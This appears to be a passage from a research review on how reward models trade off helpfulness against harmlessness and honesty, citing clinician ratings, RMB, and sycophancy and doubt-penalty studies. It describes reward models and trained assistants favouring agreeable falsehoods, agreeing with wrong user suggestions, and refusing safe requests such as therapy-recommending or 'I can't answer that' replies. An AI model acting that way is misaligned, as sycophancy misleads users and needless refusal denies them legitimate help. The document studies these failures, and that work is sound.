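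| Clinician's rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the other answer | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Better | 54.0% | 61.0% |

Only the 4.0% of comparisons in which the chosen answer was less safe than the rejected one could violate a strict priority on safety. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, 46.0%, which includes the 42.0% in which the two answers tied. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and choosing the more helpful of two equally safe answers is consistent with a strict priority.

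Even those weren't violations of an instruction. The clinicians had to choose the better response, and the paper reports no rule that put safety first.

The 4.0% is also a share of all comparisons, whereas a violation rate is a share of conflict pairs only. When the two answers had different safety ratings, clinicians chose the less safe one in 6.9% of comparisons. Many of the other comparisons in this group were probably easy because one answer was both safer and more helpful. If only one in five comparisons in the group was a conflict pair, and all the less safe choices came from those pairs, clinicians would have chosen the less safe answer in about a third of them. The paper doesn't report the number of conflict pairs.

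The true rate is hard to estimate for two reasons. The same clinician chose the preferred answer and rated its safety, so clinicians may have rated answers they liked as safer. Clinicians also agreed only moderately about harmlessness, and less about accuracy, so another rater might have judged some of the 4.0% the opposite way.

The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call the first three "surface" features, but completeness is more than a surface feature in medical advice, where a missing warning can be dangerous.

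As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every choice in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer as more harmless or more accurate, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. This is close to SafeDPO's safety-first relabelling, and it changed the ranking of the language models considerably. The refitted model ranks language models, though, and the team did not train a reward model on the corrected choices.

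### Do better judges of helpfulness judge harm worse?

If helpfulness and harmlessness compete within one score, reward models that judge one well might judge the other badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, including ordinary reward models and chatbots acting as judges, on RMB. Among the top ten, helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, which they take as a sign of a trade-off.

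Looking only at the top ten could produce much of that pattern. A model can reach the top ten by being good at both criteria or excellent at one, and leaving out the models that are poor at both makes the two abilities look opposed. Across all 19 models in the paper's results, the two rankings are positively correlated, at about 0.7 for choosing between two responses and 0.5 for picking the best of several.

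The benchmark also uses separate prompts for the two criteria, so it contains no conflict pairs in the sense needed here. It does show that models judge harm unevenly. The leading models were fairly consistent across helpfulness tasks, but on requests about sex some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

### Agreeable and polished falsehoods

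When a guideline puts honesty first, a typical conflict is between an honest answer and a more pleasing one. In 2022, an Anthropic reward model correctly ranked 86% of a set of test pairs on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but in three pairs it scored the worse response much higher. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading.

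In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward model prefers a fluent answer with false numbers to an honest one that apologises for not knowing. The false answer gives the total number of electors as 270, when it is 538. Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so the example may have been unusually hard. But crowdworkers showed similar weaknesses, often preferring responses with broken web links even though their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful".

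#### Agreement with a mistaken user

More recent reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a major benchmark. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added the user's suggestion to the question and scored the answers again.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
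|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The choice of questions rules out ignorance of the answer as the cause of these errors. The score changed when the user suggested something false, but not every change was due to agreement with the user. The older DeBERTa model stopped favouring the correct answer in about 40% of cases even when the user had suggested it, so its scores seem unstable whatever the user says. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of agreement, since it favoured right suggestions almost every time and wrong ones more than half the time.

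Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found a similar result with longer responses. For each question that contained a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average.

They also tested what happens when a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the system agree with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less often on the others.

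#### Counting wins or averaging gaps

Shapira and colleagues trace this bias back to the raters with a statistic that resembles the violation rate. They take "mixed pairs", each with one response that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it, and calculate

bias = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who prefer the endorsement. If choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the average score gap between the two kinds of response.

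A reward model can follow the priority on average and still violate it in most comparisons. Suppose one correction is compared with ten endorsements. Raters prefer nine of the endorsements to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The log odds in favor of the endorsement are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. The correction therefore scores slightly higher than the endorsements on average, but it scores lower than nine of the ten, a violation rate of 90%.

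In this example, the count is a better warning than the average score. Suppose the reference model writes the correction half the time and each of the ten endorsements 5% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of nine endorsements by 1.5 relative to the correction and almost eliminates the tenth. The share of endorsements rises from 50% to 57%, although their average score is lower than the correction's.

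It is less clear why raters would prefer a falsehood. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement may feel more supportive, or that raters may share the user's mistake. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but they haven't tested this. A second rater with access to the facts could help distinguish between these explanations. Raters who believe the falsehood need better information more than a reminder to put honesty first.

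#### Doubt and length

Reward models also penalise honest doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer had this phrase. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the phrase, even though admitting doubt makes a wrong answer less misleading.

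Trying to remove one bias can create another. Older reward models tend to favour long responses, so developers of newer ones have tried to correct for length. Fein and colleagues found that some newer models overcorrected on school mathematics problems and too often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Some of these errors are easier to repair than others. Fein and colleagues identified the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hesitant answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. This reduced the penalty for doubt, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

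### When refusals win and no harm is at stake

A reward model that always scored refusals highest would have a violation rate of zero on conflict pairs that compare a refusal with a harmful answer. It would still break the guideline by scoring refusals above good answers to safe questions.

Developers therefore also need to measure how often the less helpful response scores higher among pairs tied on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models, for example, looked best on the unsafe XSTest prompts but also favoured refusals for almost all the safe ones.

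The same four causes can produce this failure. For example, a rater may favour a refusal out of habit, a guideline may allow extra caution on sensitive topics, or people may disagree about whether a request is harmful. In one of Tanwar and Atanasova's examples, the harmlessness-only model favoured refusing a request about email, apparently for privacy reasons, while the other two models favoured an informative answer.

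Anthropic's team attributed its models' needless refusals to how it had collected labels. Early language models trained on its reward model's scores gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed slight displeasure. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so conversations became more harmful and the data rarely included excellent responses to harmful requests. Models could easily learn to get a high score by replying only "I can't answer that".

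The team had first asked crowdworkers to provoke harm and then choose the less harmful response. Some workers found this confusing and made mistakes, so a badly designed task can cause rater errors. The team partly solved the problem by training the language model on more helpfulness prompts. For later work, it recommended asking raters to choose the best possible response, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it.

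*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found further problems in the labels, including a poor definition of harmlessness. Models trained on the data could become too cautious, and more so for some demographic groups than others. An average rate of needless refusals would not show the differences between groups, so the safe test questions should include requests that are identical except for the group they mention.
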